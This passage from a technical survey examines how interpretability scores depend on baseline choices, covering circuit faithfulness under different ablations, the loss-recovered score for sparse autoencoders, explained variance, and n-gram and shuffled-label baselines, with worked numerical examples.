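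A circuit's accuracy can also exceed the full network's. Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, looked for circuits that classify the sentiment of text in Indonesian and four related languages. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct they kept about 63 of the 512 heads, set the others to their averages, and reported the remaining accuracy as a percentage of the full model's. On Buginese text the circuit scored 102.55%. They suggest that ablating the other heads may remove noise.

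Their other results suggest a less favorable interpretation. When they ablated only the circuit, the model lost 52.82% of its accuracy on Indonesian but only 17.35% on Buginese. Across the five languages, the better the circuit did alone, the less accuracy the model lost without it. The score doesn't correct for guessing, so if the full model is not much better than chance on Buginese, almost any set of heads will retain most of its accuracy. An equal number of heads chosen at random from outside the circuit retained 87.76%.

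### Averages that hide errors

Wang and colleagues averaged the logit difference over all prompts, for the circuit and for the network, and then divided the circuit's average by the network's. Suppose the network has a logit difference of 3.5 on each of two prompts, and the circuit has 7 on the first and 0 on the second. The averages are equal, so the circuit scores 100%, although it matches the network on neither prompt and gives the two candidate answers equal probability on the second.

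Averaging the percentages for individual prompts creates a different problem. Let M be the network's logit difference on a prompt and F the circuit's. The ratio of averages can be written as a weighted average of the individual ratios:

ΣF / ΣM = Σ w × (F / M), where w = M / ΣM

The ratio of averages gives the most weight to prompts on which the network strongly prefers one name. If the network's differences on two prompts are 6 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 4 and 2, the ratio of averages is 6/6.5, or 92%. The individual scores are 67% and 400%, which average 233%. A prompt's individual score grows without limit as the network's difference approaches zero. On the 0.7% of prompts where GPT-2 small prefers the wrong name, a circuit that gets the answer right gets a negative individual score.

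Miller and colleagues found such outliers, with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Even the scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. They conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not for many individual prompts, and that a good circuit's scores should also vary little between prompts. Otherwise a search for high faithfulness may find components whose errors cancel in the average. They recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

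### The ablation as part of the claim

Miller and colleagues argue that when different tests give a circuit different scores, we can't say which test is right until the researcher has said what the circuit is for. Their evidence comes from a tiny transformer that was compiled from a program instead of trained, so its algorithm is known exactly. At each position in a string, the program outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". For the string y, x, z, x, w, it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5, 0.4.

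One connection in this network runs from the input to an attention head in the second layer and carries only the position of each token. The position values are the same for every input, so resampling them changes nothing. Zero ablation removes them, and the network fails. The connection therefore belongs in the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling.

This had already caused a misleading evaluation. Conmy and colleagues tested three automated circuit-finding methods, all based on resampling or an approximation to it, against a "correct" circuit that included the connection, and the methods appeared to fall short. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on edges and compared all three with the circuit that resampling requires. Each method recovered that circuit perfectly.

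The same applies to the indirect-object task. Zero ablation removes the information that a name comes next, so it should be used to test a circuit that is meant to include the mechanism for deciding this. A circuit meant only to choose which name comes next should be tested with mean ablation over ABC prompts. Under this view, the 87% measures how well 26 heads choose between two names when the rest of the network supplies the information that a name comes next.

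This argument does not make all the differences harmless. The score also changed with the number of prompts in the average and the order of averaging, and neither has any bearing on what the circuit is for.

### How a benchmark handles the choice

*MIB*, by Aaron Mueller and colleagues, compares methods for finding circuits on four tasks, including identifying indirect objects, and fixes most of these choices in advance. Its score, f, is the formula from the first section with logit differences in place of losses, and its baseline is the network with every component ablated. The replacement values for ablated components come from a fixed altered version of each prompt. If a prompt introduces Nick and John and ends with "Nick offered a nail to", one alteration changes the last "Nick" to "John", which changes the right answer from "John" to "Nick".

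With that alteration, the fully ablated network behaves as if given the altered prompt and assigns the wrong name a higher logit. If its logit difference is −3.56, a circuit that assigns both names equal logits scores 3.56/7.12, or 50%, compared with 0% on the scale of Wang and colleagues. Their circuit, whose average logit difference is 3.10, would score 94% if only the baseline changed.

Mueller and colleagues do not judge a method by a single circuit. They have it produce circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's edges to all of them, and plot the score against size. They then compute two areas:

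- CPR = ∫ f dk, the area under the curve, which rewards finding the parts that help with the task. Higher is better.
- CMD = ∫ |1 − f| dk, the area between the curve and 1, which rewards matching the network. Lower is better.

Here k is the fraction of edges in the circuit. A score above 100% raises CPR but worsens CMD, which measures how far circuits are from matching the full network. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, a method that tests every edge individually had a CPR of 2.30, meaning that its circuits averaged 230% of the network's performance. When the same method selected edges with any strong effect, helpful or harmful, its CMD was 0.02, close to a perfect match. Even a useless method gets a CPR above 0. If its circuits score 0 at every size up to half of the edges, the straight line from there to the full network's score of 1 encloses an area of 0.25.

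Node circuits do badly on this benchmark, partly because its measure of circuit size counts all of a node's outgoing edges when the node is included. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, a fast gradient-based method had a CMD of 0.03 when it selected edges and 0.38 when it selected nodes.

The benchmark also tests whether the choice of ablation during the circuit search matters. The table shows that gradient-based method's results with three kinds of replacement: activations from the altered prompt (counterfactual), averages, and optimal constants. Mueller and colleagues calculated CPR and CMD with counterfactual ablation in all three cases.

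| Test | Counterfactual | Mean | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMD, indirect objects, GPT-2 small (lower is better) | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| CMD, indirect objects, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| CMD, multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| CPR, indirect objects, GPT-2 small (higher is better) | 1.20 | 0.29 | 0.95 |
| CPR, indirect objects, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
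| CPR, multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Recovery of a known circuit (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

Here the rankings change as well as the scores. Searching for circuits with counterfactual ablation beat searching with mean ablation on CMD in all 11 combinations of task and model, but on CPR in only nine. On the indirect-object task in Qwen-2.5, the counterfactual search had a CPR about as low as that of a useless method.

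Mueller and colleagues expected counterfactual searches to do best because they resemble the test. The last row of the table supports that explanation. It comes from a small transformer that they trained to use a known circuit, so they could check the chosen edges directly instead of scoring them by ablation. On this check, counterfactual ablation came last of the three. The differences are small and come from a single model, so they do not show that averages are better, but they do suggest that some of the counterfactual method's lead on the other tests comes from the choice of test.

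### When the choice made little difference

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Michael Li and Nishant Subramani found circuits for six tasks in five models with between 2 and 4 billion parameters. They used two automated methods, EAP-IG and RelP, and built circuits from either whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) or single neurons. Their main experiments used zero ablation, and they repeated them with averages over altered prompts in place of zeros.

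They ablated the circuit and left the rest of the network running, the reverse of the test that produced the 87%. They define "necessity" as the accuracy lost by ablating the circuit minus the accuracy lost by ablating a matched random set, divided by the model's normal accuracy. They also measured a "specificity gap", which is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is ablated minus the accuracy it loses when other tasks' circuits are ablated, in percentage points.

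| Circuits | Necessity, zero | Necessity, mean | Specificity gap, zero | Specificity gap, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Components, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

The main finding held under both ablations. Ablating a task's component circuit damages that task only a little more than ablating another task's circuit does, while neuron circuits are much more specific. Changing the ablation moved necessity by at most 0.05 and the gap by at most 6.7 points. The only change of order in the table is between the two kinds of neuron circuit, whose necessity was almost equal to begin with. The accuracy drops under the two ablations had a correlation of 0.97 for components, 0.86 for neurons with EAP-IG and 0.80 for neurons with RelP.

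Some individual results did change with the ablation. Under zero ablation, the necessity of RelP's neuron circuits was similar across the five models, at 0.48 to 0.52. Changing the ablation lowered it from 0.48 to 0.39 in Llama-3.2-3B and from 0.49 to 0.36 in the instruction-tuned version. The method used to find the circuit had a much larger effect than the ablation. For component circuits, necessity was 0.56 with EAP-IG and 0.11 with RelP.

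These results do not contradict those of Miller and colleagues. Li and Subramani ablated a small part of each network, so the filler replaced few of the activations, whereas in the indirect-object test it replaced nearly all of them. Their claims also compare circuits under the same ablation, and such comparisons can hold even if a change of ablation raises or lowers every score. They did not repeat the experiments with resampling or with edges, the two changes whose effects Miller and colleagues compared most directly.

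### What a paper must state

Miller and colleagues offer two firm rules. Researchers should test a circuit made of edges by ablating edges, and a circuit with token positions at those positions. For the other choices they see no single correct answer and ask for a precise description. To make a score reproducible, the description has to cover:

- the units in the circuit and the parts of the network that the test never ablates. Wang and colleagues left all the MLP layers running. With every MLP after the first layer knocked out, GPT-2 small can't do the task, so a test that included the MLPs could give a very different result;
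- the token positions, and whether the test starts from the normal or the altered prompt;
- the source of the replacement values, including the number of prompts and any grouping by template or position;
- the measure, the baseline and the order of averaging;
- the mix of test prompts and the spread of scores across them;
- the ablation used to find the circuit, if it differs from the one used to score it. Wang and colleagues searched by replacing a head's signal along selected paths with activations from single ABC prompts, then scored the circuit by replacing whole heads with averages.

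## Loss recovered as a score for sparse autoencoders

Most research on sparse autoencoders reports the same score, loss recovered, with zeroed activations as the baseline. Measuring it takes three runs of the language model over the same text, as *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) sets out: one with the model unchanged, one with the autoencoder's reconstructions in place of the activations at a chosen point, and one with those activations set to zero. The three losses go into the formula

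loss recovered = 1 − (spliced loss − original loss) / (baseline loss − original loss)

In the 2024 conference version of *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues applied loss recovered to Google's language model Gemma-7B. One of their autoencoders reads activations after layer 6 and uses an average of 14.3 of its 131,072 dictionary entries per token. The original loss is 2.5426 nats, the spliced loss 2.6312 and the baseline loss 16.1549, so the score is 1 − 0.0886/13.6123, or 99.35%.

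The practice goes back to Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, who in 2023 trained autoencoders on the MLP activations of a one-layer language model. With a dictionary of 4,096 entries, replacing the activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions raised the loss by 21% of the increase caused by zeroing the MLP, so they reported that their features recovered 79% of the loss. A dictionary of 131,072 entries recovered 94.5%. They advised caution about these numbers, partly because they expected each further gain to require more and more features, and partly because they doubted that every feature was fully interpretable.

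Zero was a natural baseline for that model, which has only one MLP layer. Zeroing the layer's activations more or less removes it, so the 79% is a share of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions. Later researchers applied the formula to other parts of larger models, where zeroing activations has quite different effects.

### How the position of the autoencoder changes the score

The residual stream is the running total that each attention or MLP layer reads and adds its output to. Zeroing one layer's output removes only that addition, so later layers still receive the outputs of all the others. Zeroing the residual stream erases the whole total, including the information about which token the model is reading.

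Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the losses for four layers of Gemma-7B. Each cell below gives the rise in loss, in nats, from zeroing that part of the model. The number in brackets is the score of a hypothetical autoencoder that raises the loss by 0.1 nats at the same point.

| Layer | Attention output | MLP output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.187 (46%) | 0.234 (57%) | 13.6 (99.3%) |
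| 13 | 0.014 (−614%) | 0.045 (−121%) | 27.8 (99.6%) |
| 20 | 0.030 (−233%) | 0.146 (31%) | 17.0 (99.4%) |
| 27 | 0.539 (81%) | 23.6 (99.6%) | 9.9 (99.0%) |

The same 0.1-nat increase in loss scores anywhere from −614% to 99.6%. Zeroing an attention or MLP output usually does little harm, so 0.1 nats is large by comparison. The exception is the MLP in layer 27, the model's last layer, where zeroing does as much harm as it does in the residual stream.

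When the residual stream after layer 27 is set to zero, the model has no information left to predict from and gives every token the same probability. Its loss of 12.45 nats is the loss from guessing uniformly over Gemma's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. Zeroing the residual stream at the three earlier layers gives losses between 16 and 30 nats, so the baseline there is a model that does much worse than guessing.

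The effect is just as clear in real autoencoders. These three come from layer 20 of Gemma-7B and use similar numbers of dictionary entries.

| Point in layer 20 | Active entries per token | Rise in loss from the autoencoder | Rise in loss from zeroing | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 22.8 | 0.0035 | 0.0300 | 88.2% |
| MLP output | 24.4 | 0.0177 | 0.1455 | 87.8% |
| Residual stream | 28.5 | 0.2418 | 17.0465 | 98.6% |

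The residual-stream autoencoder has the highest score, 98.6%, but it increases the model's loss about 14 times as much as the MLP autoencoder does. Removing the layer's MLP output would increase the loss less than splicing in the residual-stream autoencoder does.

Small denominators also make scores unstable. At the attention output of layer 13, where zeroing raises the loss by only 0.014 nats, an autoencoder with 13 active entries scored 77% and one with 28 scored 64%, although the losses with each spliced in differed by less than 0.002 nats.

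### The exchange over zero ablation

Rajamanoharan and colleagues announced the first version of their paper on the AI Alignment Forum in April 2024. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, commented to ask why zero ablation should be the most relevant baseline. It had made the loss drastically worse in his experiments, so he was unsure that recovering 90% meant much. He guessed that GPT-2 would recover 90% of GPT-4's loss by this measure, though it clearly explains only a tiny fraction of what GPT-4 can do. He suggested asking how much less compute it would take to train a model to the spliced loss. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, with Gao as lead author, later reported this comparison for GPT-4.

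The Gemma figures support Gao's suspicion. At the residual stream after layer 13, the baseline loss is 30.36 nats and the original loss is 2.54, so any substitute that keeps the loss below 5.32 nats scores at least 90%. A loss of 5.32 nats means a typical probability of 0.5% for the right token, compared with 7.9% for the intact model.

Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy, who co-wrote the paper, largely agreed with him about the baseline. Nanda called it "pretty sketchy" and preferred mean ablation, especially for the residual stream. Conmy said that they had used zeros mostly for continuity with Anthropic's earlier work, and because a mean baseline requires explaining where the mean comes from. He promised that an updated version would list all the losses so that readers could rescale the scores. The figures above come from the tables in that version.

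Nanda's defence was that the choice of baseline did not affect the paper's argument. The paper compares standard autoencoders, which use one calculation to decide both which dictionary entries are active and how strongly, with gated autoencoders, which separate the two decisions. At any one point in a model, the original and baseline losses are the same for every autoencoder, so the score is a linear function of the spliced loss. A different baseline changes only the formula's denominator, D, which is the baseline loss minus the original loss, so the autoencoders stay in the same order as long as D is positive. The conference paper likewise states that using mean ablation or the raw rise in loss would change only the labels on the vertical axis of its graphs.

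This defence covers the paper's main finding, that gated autoencoders need about half as many active entries to reach a comparable loss. Two autoencoders with equal losses at the same point have equal scores under any baseline. The argument requires the same model, the same point in it and the same test text, and it fails for several other common uses of the score:

- Comparing layers or types of activation. D varies by a factor of nearly 2,000 in the Gemma table.
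- Averaging over several points. Suppose one design is better by 0.003 nats at the layer-20 attention output and another is better by 0.1 nats in the residual stream. The first gains 10 points and the second 0.6, so the average favours the first, although the second design's advantage in loss is more than 30 times as large.
- Judging the size of an improvement. In the residual stream at layer 13, going from 5.4 to 13.1 active entries cut the rise in loss from 0.47 to 0.21 nats, but the score only moved from 98.3% to 99.25%.
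- Claiming that an autoencoder explains a given share of the model, which is the claim Gao's GPT-2 example was meant to undermine.

### Mean ablation and the raw rise in loss

Rajamanoharan and colleagues consider the mean a better-justified baseline than zero. An autoencoder with no active entries still outputs its fixed offset, which is usually close to the average activation. This output contains no information about the input, so it should score about 0%, but a zero baseline gives the autoencoder credit for supplying the average.

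In their tables, a standard autoencoder on the MLP output of layer 6 scored 42% on loss recovered with an average of only 0.2 active entries per token. If its spliced loss of 2.677 nats is used as a rough stand-in for the loss under mean ablation, better autoencoders on the same output score lower. A gated autoencoder with 4 active entries per token drops from 74% to 54%, and one with 45 drops from 89% to 81%.

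However, a mean baseline can fail completely. At the attention output of layer 27, a standard autoencoder with almost no active entries scored 121% with a zero baseline, because it lowered the model's loss from 2.54 to 2.43 nats. The researchers found that their text differed from Gemma's pretraining data and that, on this text, replacing the attention output with its mean improved the model's predictions. With a mean baseline, D would be negative, so an autoencoder that damaged the model more would score higher.

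The raw rise in cross-entropy avoids these problems because it uses no baseline. It allows direct comparisons between different points in the same model, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues switched to it in their next paper on autoencoders. But it favours points that matter little to the model. Replacing the attention output of layer 13 with zeros would raise the loss by 0.014 nats, while the best residual-stream autoencoder in their tables for that layer raised it by 0.036 nats, using 146 active entries. The raw rise correctly ranks the zeros as less harmful, but it doesn't reflect the fact that they explain nothing about the layer they replace. Reporting all three losses allows a reader to calculate either measure.

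### KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which also served as the loss in Li and Janson's work on optimal ablation, compares the spliced model's predictions with the original model's. At each position it is

KL = Σ p(t) log [p(t) / q(t)]

where p(t) and q(t) are the probabilities that the original and spliced models give to token t, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The rise in cross-entropy averages the same logarithm over the tokens that actually came next in the text. The two measures would agree on average if the original model's probabilities matched the true frequencies of the tokens.

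The rise in cross-entropy and the KL divergence can disagree because the original model's predictions don't exactly match the distribution of the text. Suppose the text continues with A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. The original model gives each a probability of 50%, while the spliced model gives them 70% and 30%. Splicing lowers the cross-entropy by 0.08 nats, which would produce a score above 100%, but the KL divergence is 0.09 nats because the predictions have changed. KL divergence is therefore the better measure of whether the substitute preserves the model's behaviour, including its mistakes. Like the raw rise in loss, it has no natural value that means "nothing explained", so converting it to a percentage would also require a baseline.

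### Explained variance

Explained variance measures the reconstruction directly, without running the rest of the model. The usual formula is

explained variance = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − μ‖²

where x is an activation, x̂ its reconstruction and μ the average activation, with both sums taken over all tokens. It has the same form as loss recovered, with squared error in place of the model's loss. The baseline is a substitute that always outputs the mean, so 0% has a clear meaning at every point in the network.

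Stefan Heimersheim of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that two widely used software packages, SAELens and SAEBench, calculated something else under the same name. They divided the squared error by the squared distance from the mean for each token separately, and then averaged the ratios:

explained variance = 1 − average of ( ‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x − μ‖² )

This version gives more weight to tokens whose activations lie near the mean. Suppose one token has a squared distance of 100 from the mean and a squared error of 10, and another has a squared distance of 2 and a squared error of 1. The first formula gives 1 − 11/102, or 89%. The second averages the ratios 0.1 and 0.5 and gives 1 − 0.3, or 70%.

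Heimersheim learned of the difference from another researcher, Josh Engels, after comparing his numbers with SAEBench's and getting nonsensical results. He had used K-means clustering, which replaces each activation with the nearest of a fixed set of points, much like an autoencoder with one active entry. On layer 4 of the small language model Pythia-70M, the two formulas for explained variance gave 0.80 and 0.72 for the same 4,096 clusters. Across several autoencoders, the two values were roughly proportional, but their ratio differed between layers 3 and 4. Rankings within a layer were therefore fairly reliable, but comparisons between layers or papers were not.

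In his corrected results, K-means explained 72% to 87% of the variance, while autoencoders often exceed 90%. He didn't consider this evidence for or against autoencoders. The results do suggest that a score in the 80s is unimpressive, since clustering activations can produce one.

Explained variance can also be high when the autoencoder badly damages the model's predictions. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, a research log from February 2026, describes an autoencoder with 8 active entries in the middle of Pythia-410M. It explained 96.1% of the variance, but splicing it into the model raised the loss by 76.5%. A similar autoencoder in the smaller Pythia-70M explained only 80.7% of the variance but raised the loss by less, 66%.

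The log contains two explanations for the mismatch. The variance of the activations was about 18 times as large in the larger model, so the squared error was a smaller share of the variance even though it was nearly four times as large. Later layers may also depend heavily on directions in which the activations vary little. For a small reconstruction error δ, the change in loss is approximately g · δ, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation. Explained variance doesn't depend on g, so errors of equal size count the same however much their directions affect the loss.

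The comparison between the two models is weak, because the autoencoders had little training and the confidence intervals for the loss overlap. When the autoencoders had ten times as much training and 32 active entries, the loss rose less in the larger model than in the smaller one. More training also showed that explained variance is insensitive to large changes in loss. In Pythia-70M, five times as much training halved the rise in loss, from 66% to 33%, but increased explained variance only from 0.807 to 0.863.

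The log's score also divides the rise in loss by the original loss and subtracts the result from 1, which is equivalent to using a baseline of twice the original loss. A 76.5% rise therefore scores 23.5%. At the residual stream after layer 12 of Pythia-2.8B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured a loss of 1.97 nats for the original model and 10.66 nats with zero ablation. With that zero-ablation baseline, the same percentage rise would score 83%. The log includes a warning not to compare its scores with those from papers that use zero ablation.

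### What SAEBench and recent papers report

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024), a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, defines its cross-entropy loss score in the same way as loss recovered, with a zero-ablation baseline. The paper gives the score's range as 0 to 1, but the Gemma and Pythia tables of Rajamanoharan and colleagues contain scores from −3.5% to 127%.

The benchmark's software also calculates KL divergence, explained variance, mean squared error and other measures. The accompanying paper, *SAEBench* (2025), measures loss recovered on 3,200 sequences of 128 tokens from web pages in OpenWebText. It excludes the special start, end and padding tokens because some autoencoders were not trained on them. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used sequences of 1,024 tokens for Gemma-7B. Models generally predict better with more context, so the same autoencoder could score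 differently under the two procedures.

Later papers have mostly kept the zero baseline or taken the score from SAEBench. *Beyond Redundancy* uses the zero-ablation formula unchanged. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) reports SAEBench's loss score with explained variance, and *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) reports the same loss score with KL divergence. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses SAEBench's cross-entropy and KL measures and finds that autoencoders with partly random weights do only modestly worse than fully trained ones.

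SAEBench mostly uses the score to compare autoencoders at the same point in the same model, where the choice of baseline is harmless. Its 2025 release includes seven autoencoder designs, each trained on one layer of Pythia-160M and one of Gemma-2-2B at several sizes and levels of sparsity. The benchmark also includes principal component analysis, a standard method that rewrites each activation along a fixed set of axes. This method reconstructs activations perfectly but needs about as many active components as the activation has entries, so its loss score is useful only alongside the sparsity.

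Even a fair ranking by loss recovered may not identify the most useful autoencoder. In the 2025 release, Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn nested dictionaries of increasing size, did best on five of the eight measures at typical sparsity levels. These included tests of whether changing one concept in the model leaves others alone. But they did slightly worse than the other designs on the traditional trade-off between sparsity and fidelity. On the rest of the benchmark, Karvonen and colleagues also found it hard to distinguish several designs that had mainly aimed at better reconstruction.

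## Constant, unigram and bigram predictors as baselines

An ablated network can do much worse than uniform guessing, so a score that uses one as its 0% mark may give an explanation credit merely for matching uniform guessing. Researchers can instead set the 0% mark with a very simple predictor, such as one that uses only how often each token occurs. Its loss depends only on the text and the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so it stays the same whichever part of the network the explanation covers.

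### How to compute each predictor

The crudest predictor gives each of the V tokens in the vocabulary a probability of 1/V. Its loss is ln V on any text, which is about 10.8 nats for the 50,277-token vocabulary of Bushnaq and colleagues' model.

A constant predictor can give different answers different probabilities, but it gives the same ones for every input. The best constant predictor sets each probability to the answer's frequency in the data, p(t), and its loss is then the entropy of those frequencies:

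H(p) = −Σ p(t) ln p(t)

When the answers are tokens, researchers call this the unigram model. A bigram model also looks at the current token, s, and predicts the next token, t, from counts of pairs:

p(t | s) = (number of times t follows s) / (number of times any token follows s)

A trigram model does the same with the last two tokens, and an n-gram model with the last n − 1.

Suppose a text has a vocabulary of four tokens, a, b, c and d. Every second token is a. Each of the others is b with probability 3/4 and c with probability 1/4, and d never appears. The uniform predictor has a loss of ln 4, or 1.39 nats. The unigram model uses the frequencies 1/2, 3/8, 1/8 and 0, which lowers the loss to 0.97. The bigram model has zero loss after b or c, because a always follows. After a, the next token is either b or c, and the average loss is 0.56. Half of the predictions are of this kind, so the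 overall loss is 0.28. A trigram model does no better, because each choice between b and c is independent of the earlier ones.

These figures assume that the researcher counts and tests on the same text. If the counts come from another text with frequencies q, the unigram loss rises by the KL divergence, to H(p) + KL(p ‖ q). The bigram loss can rise much more. A vocabulary of 50,277 tokens has about 2.5 billion possible pairs, and a pair missing from the counted text gets a probability of zero, which makes the loss infinite if the pair appears in the test text. The usual remedy is to mix in some of the unigram probability. A paper that reports a bigram baseline should therefore name the text used for counting and the method used for unseen pairs.

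### Measured losses on the Pile

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, counted tokens and token pairs in the Pile, the text collection EleutherAI used to train its Pythia language models. They report an entropy of 2.89 bits per byte for the unigram distribution and 2.04 for the bigram distribution. Using the current token to predict the next one therefore reduces the unigram loss by 29%.

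Losses in bits per byte can be compared across tokenizers, but most scores use nats per token. Multiplying bits per byte by ln 2 and by the average number of bytes per token gives nats per token. At an assumed 4 bytes per token, the unigram loss is about 8.0 nats and the bigram loss about 5.7. At 3.5 bytes, they would be 7.0 and 4.9. Longer tokens give a higher loss per token on the same text, so a baseline measured with one tokenizer does not apply to a model that uses another.

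Language models seem to learn unigram and bigram statistics very early. Belrose and colleagues generated artificial text from unigram and bigram models and measured Pythia's loss on it at many points during training. The loss on both kinds of text reached a first minimum between steps 64 and 256, with unigram text getting there first. It then rose for a while as the models learned the richer structure of real text. An explanation that only matches the bigram model may therefore capture little more than what a network learns in its first few hundred steps.

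### Longer n-grams

Baselines that use longer contexts are harder to beat, but the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length, and most long contexts never occur twice. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, therefore estimated the baseline losses with transformers instead of counts. They trained the models on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and recorded the loss separately for each number n of preceding tokens. This loss cannot fall below H_n, the loss of a perfect predictor that sees only those n tokens, and it approaches H_n as the training data grows.

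They assume that the benefit of more context shrinks as a power law,

H_n − H_∞ ∝ n^(−γ)

where H_∞ is the loss of a perfect predictor with unlimited context. They estimated γ at 0.325 for TinyStories and 0.265 for WikiText. Doubling the context would then close about 20% of the remaining gap on TinyStories and 17% on WikiText. The improvement is slow and has no obvious stopping point, so "an n-gram baseline" means little until the researcher gives n. The estimates also err in one direction. A network that has not fully learned the short-range statistics has a loss above H_n, and using that loss as a baseline makes the explanation look better.

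*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) compared a transformer's predictions with n-gram rules based on counts from its training data. A rule may keep a token of the context, drop it, or treat it as a wildcard that matches anything. For each context, Nguyen picked the rule whose prediction was closest to the transformer's, from sets of up to 378 rules. The chosen rule and the transformer agreed on the most likely next token 79% of the time on TinyStories and 68% on Wikipedia. These figures are not baseline scores, because choosing the rule requires the transformer's own prediction.

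Picking the rule requires the transformer's output, so the procedure cannot predict text by itself and has no loss of its own to put on the scale. The 79% figure therefore does not mean that n-grams explain 79% of the model. Nguyen similarly calls the rules a description of the predictions and leaves open how one would know in advance which rule applies.

### The bigram model as the smallest transformer

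A bigram table is also the best a transformer with no layers can do. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes such a model as two matrices. One turns the current token into a vector, and the other turns that vector into a score for every possible next token. The model has no attention heads to move information between positions, so it can use only the current token, and training pushes its scores towards the log bigram probabilities. It usually can't match them exactly, because its two matrices hold far fewer numbers than the full bigram table.

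Every larger transformer has the same direct path from input to output. Elhage and colleagues found that this path often supplies token pairs that no general grammatical rule would predict, such as "Obama" after "Barack". A transformer with one layer of attention heads and no MLPs adds what they call skip-trigrams, in which a token anywhere earlier in the text changes what the model predicts after the current token.

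*Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) found small sets of parameters in larger trained models that make bigram predictions. These sets are concentrated in the first MLP layer, and some contain less than 0.2% of the model's parameters. A very small circuit might therefore get a fairly low loss just by including these parameters, whatever else it leaves out.

### One spliced loss against each baseline

The running example has an original loss of 2 nats and a spliced loss of 3. The table gives its score against the ablated network from the first section, which has a loss of 13, and against three trivial predictors. The unigram and bigram losses are the Pile entropies, assuming 4 bytes per token. The last column gives the scores for a much worse explanation, with a spliced loss of 6.

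| Baseline | Baseline loss | Score at spliced loss 3 | Score at spliced loss 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablated network (example) | 13 | 91% | 64% |
| Uniform | 10.8 | 89% | 55% |
| Unigram | 8.0 | 83% | 33% |
| Bigram | 5.7 | 73% | −9% |

Trivial predictors would be stronger baselines on text that is easier to predict. As an illustration, if the unigram and bigram losses were 7 and 4.5 nats, an explanation with a spliced loss of 3 nats would score 80% against the unigram baseline and 60% against the bigram baseline.

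The last score is negative because the spliced network has a loss of 6 nats, which is worse than the bigram table's 5.7. On the ablation scale, the same explanation appears to account for nearly two-thirds of the model. The bigram table would score 67% against the ablated network and 59% against uniform guessing if it were treated as an explanation, even though it contains no information about how the network works.

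A reader can convert a published score from one baseline to another if the paper gives the losses. With original loss L and baseline losses B₁ and B₂, the unexplained shares are related by

1 − score₂ = (1 − score₁) × (B₁ − L) / (B₂ − L)

In the residual stream after layer 13 of Gemma-7B, a loss of 5.32 nats scores 90% when the baseline is zero ablation but only 72% when it is uniform guessing. That loss is not far below the estimated 5.7 nats of the bigram model on the Pile, though the two figures come from different texts and tokenizers.

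Trivial predictors work best as baselines for an explanation of the whole network. When an explanation replaces only one layer, most of the score comes from the rest of the network. Gemma-7B with the MLP output of layer 20 set to zero scores 98.5% against uniform guessing, so an explanation of that layer that always outputs zero would get the same score. For a single layer, the ablated network is a more demanding baseline, and a baseline taken from word statistics makes it hard to tell good explanations from bad ones.

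### The shuffled-label baseline

Causal scrubbing uses another kind of baseline. Redwood Research runs the original model on the dataset and shuffles the correct answers, so that each prediction is scored against the answer to some other input. The average loss on these mismatched pairs is set as 0%. Redwood Research chose this baseline because causal scrubbing aims to explain why the model makes the guesses it makes. Someone with no idea why could only propose that the model's outputs are unrelated to its inputs, and shuffling tests that proposal.

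As Redwood Research acknowledges, the shuffled loss is higher than the loss of a calibrated guess made without information. The reason follows from the definition. After shuffling, the answers have their usual frequencies p whatever the model predicted. If the model's prediction for some input is q, its expected loss on a random answer is

−Σ p(t) ln q(t) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

and averaging over the model's predictions gives

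shuffled loss = H(p) + average KL(p ‖ q)

The shuffled loss equals H(p), the loss of the best constant predictor, plus a divergence that grows as the model's predictions depart from the base rates. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the model predicts the base rates on every input. For a language model, the answers are tokens, so H(p) is the unigram loss and the shuffled loss lies above it.

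Confidence alone can therefore raise a score. Suppose a task has two equally common labels, so a constant guess has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. One model always gives the right label a probability of 0.9, and another gives it 0.999. Each model's explanation has a spliced loss of 0.5 nats.

| Probability of the right label | Original loss | Shuffled loss | Score, shuffled baseline | Score, constant baseline |
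|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 1.20 | 64% | 33% |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 3.45 | 86% | 28% |

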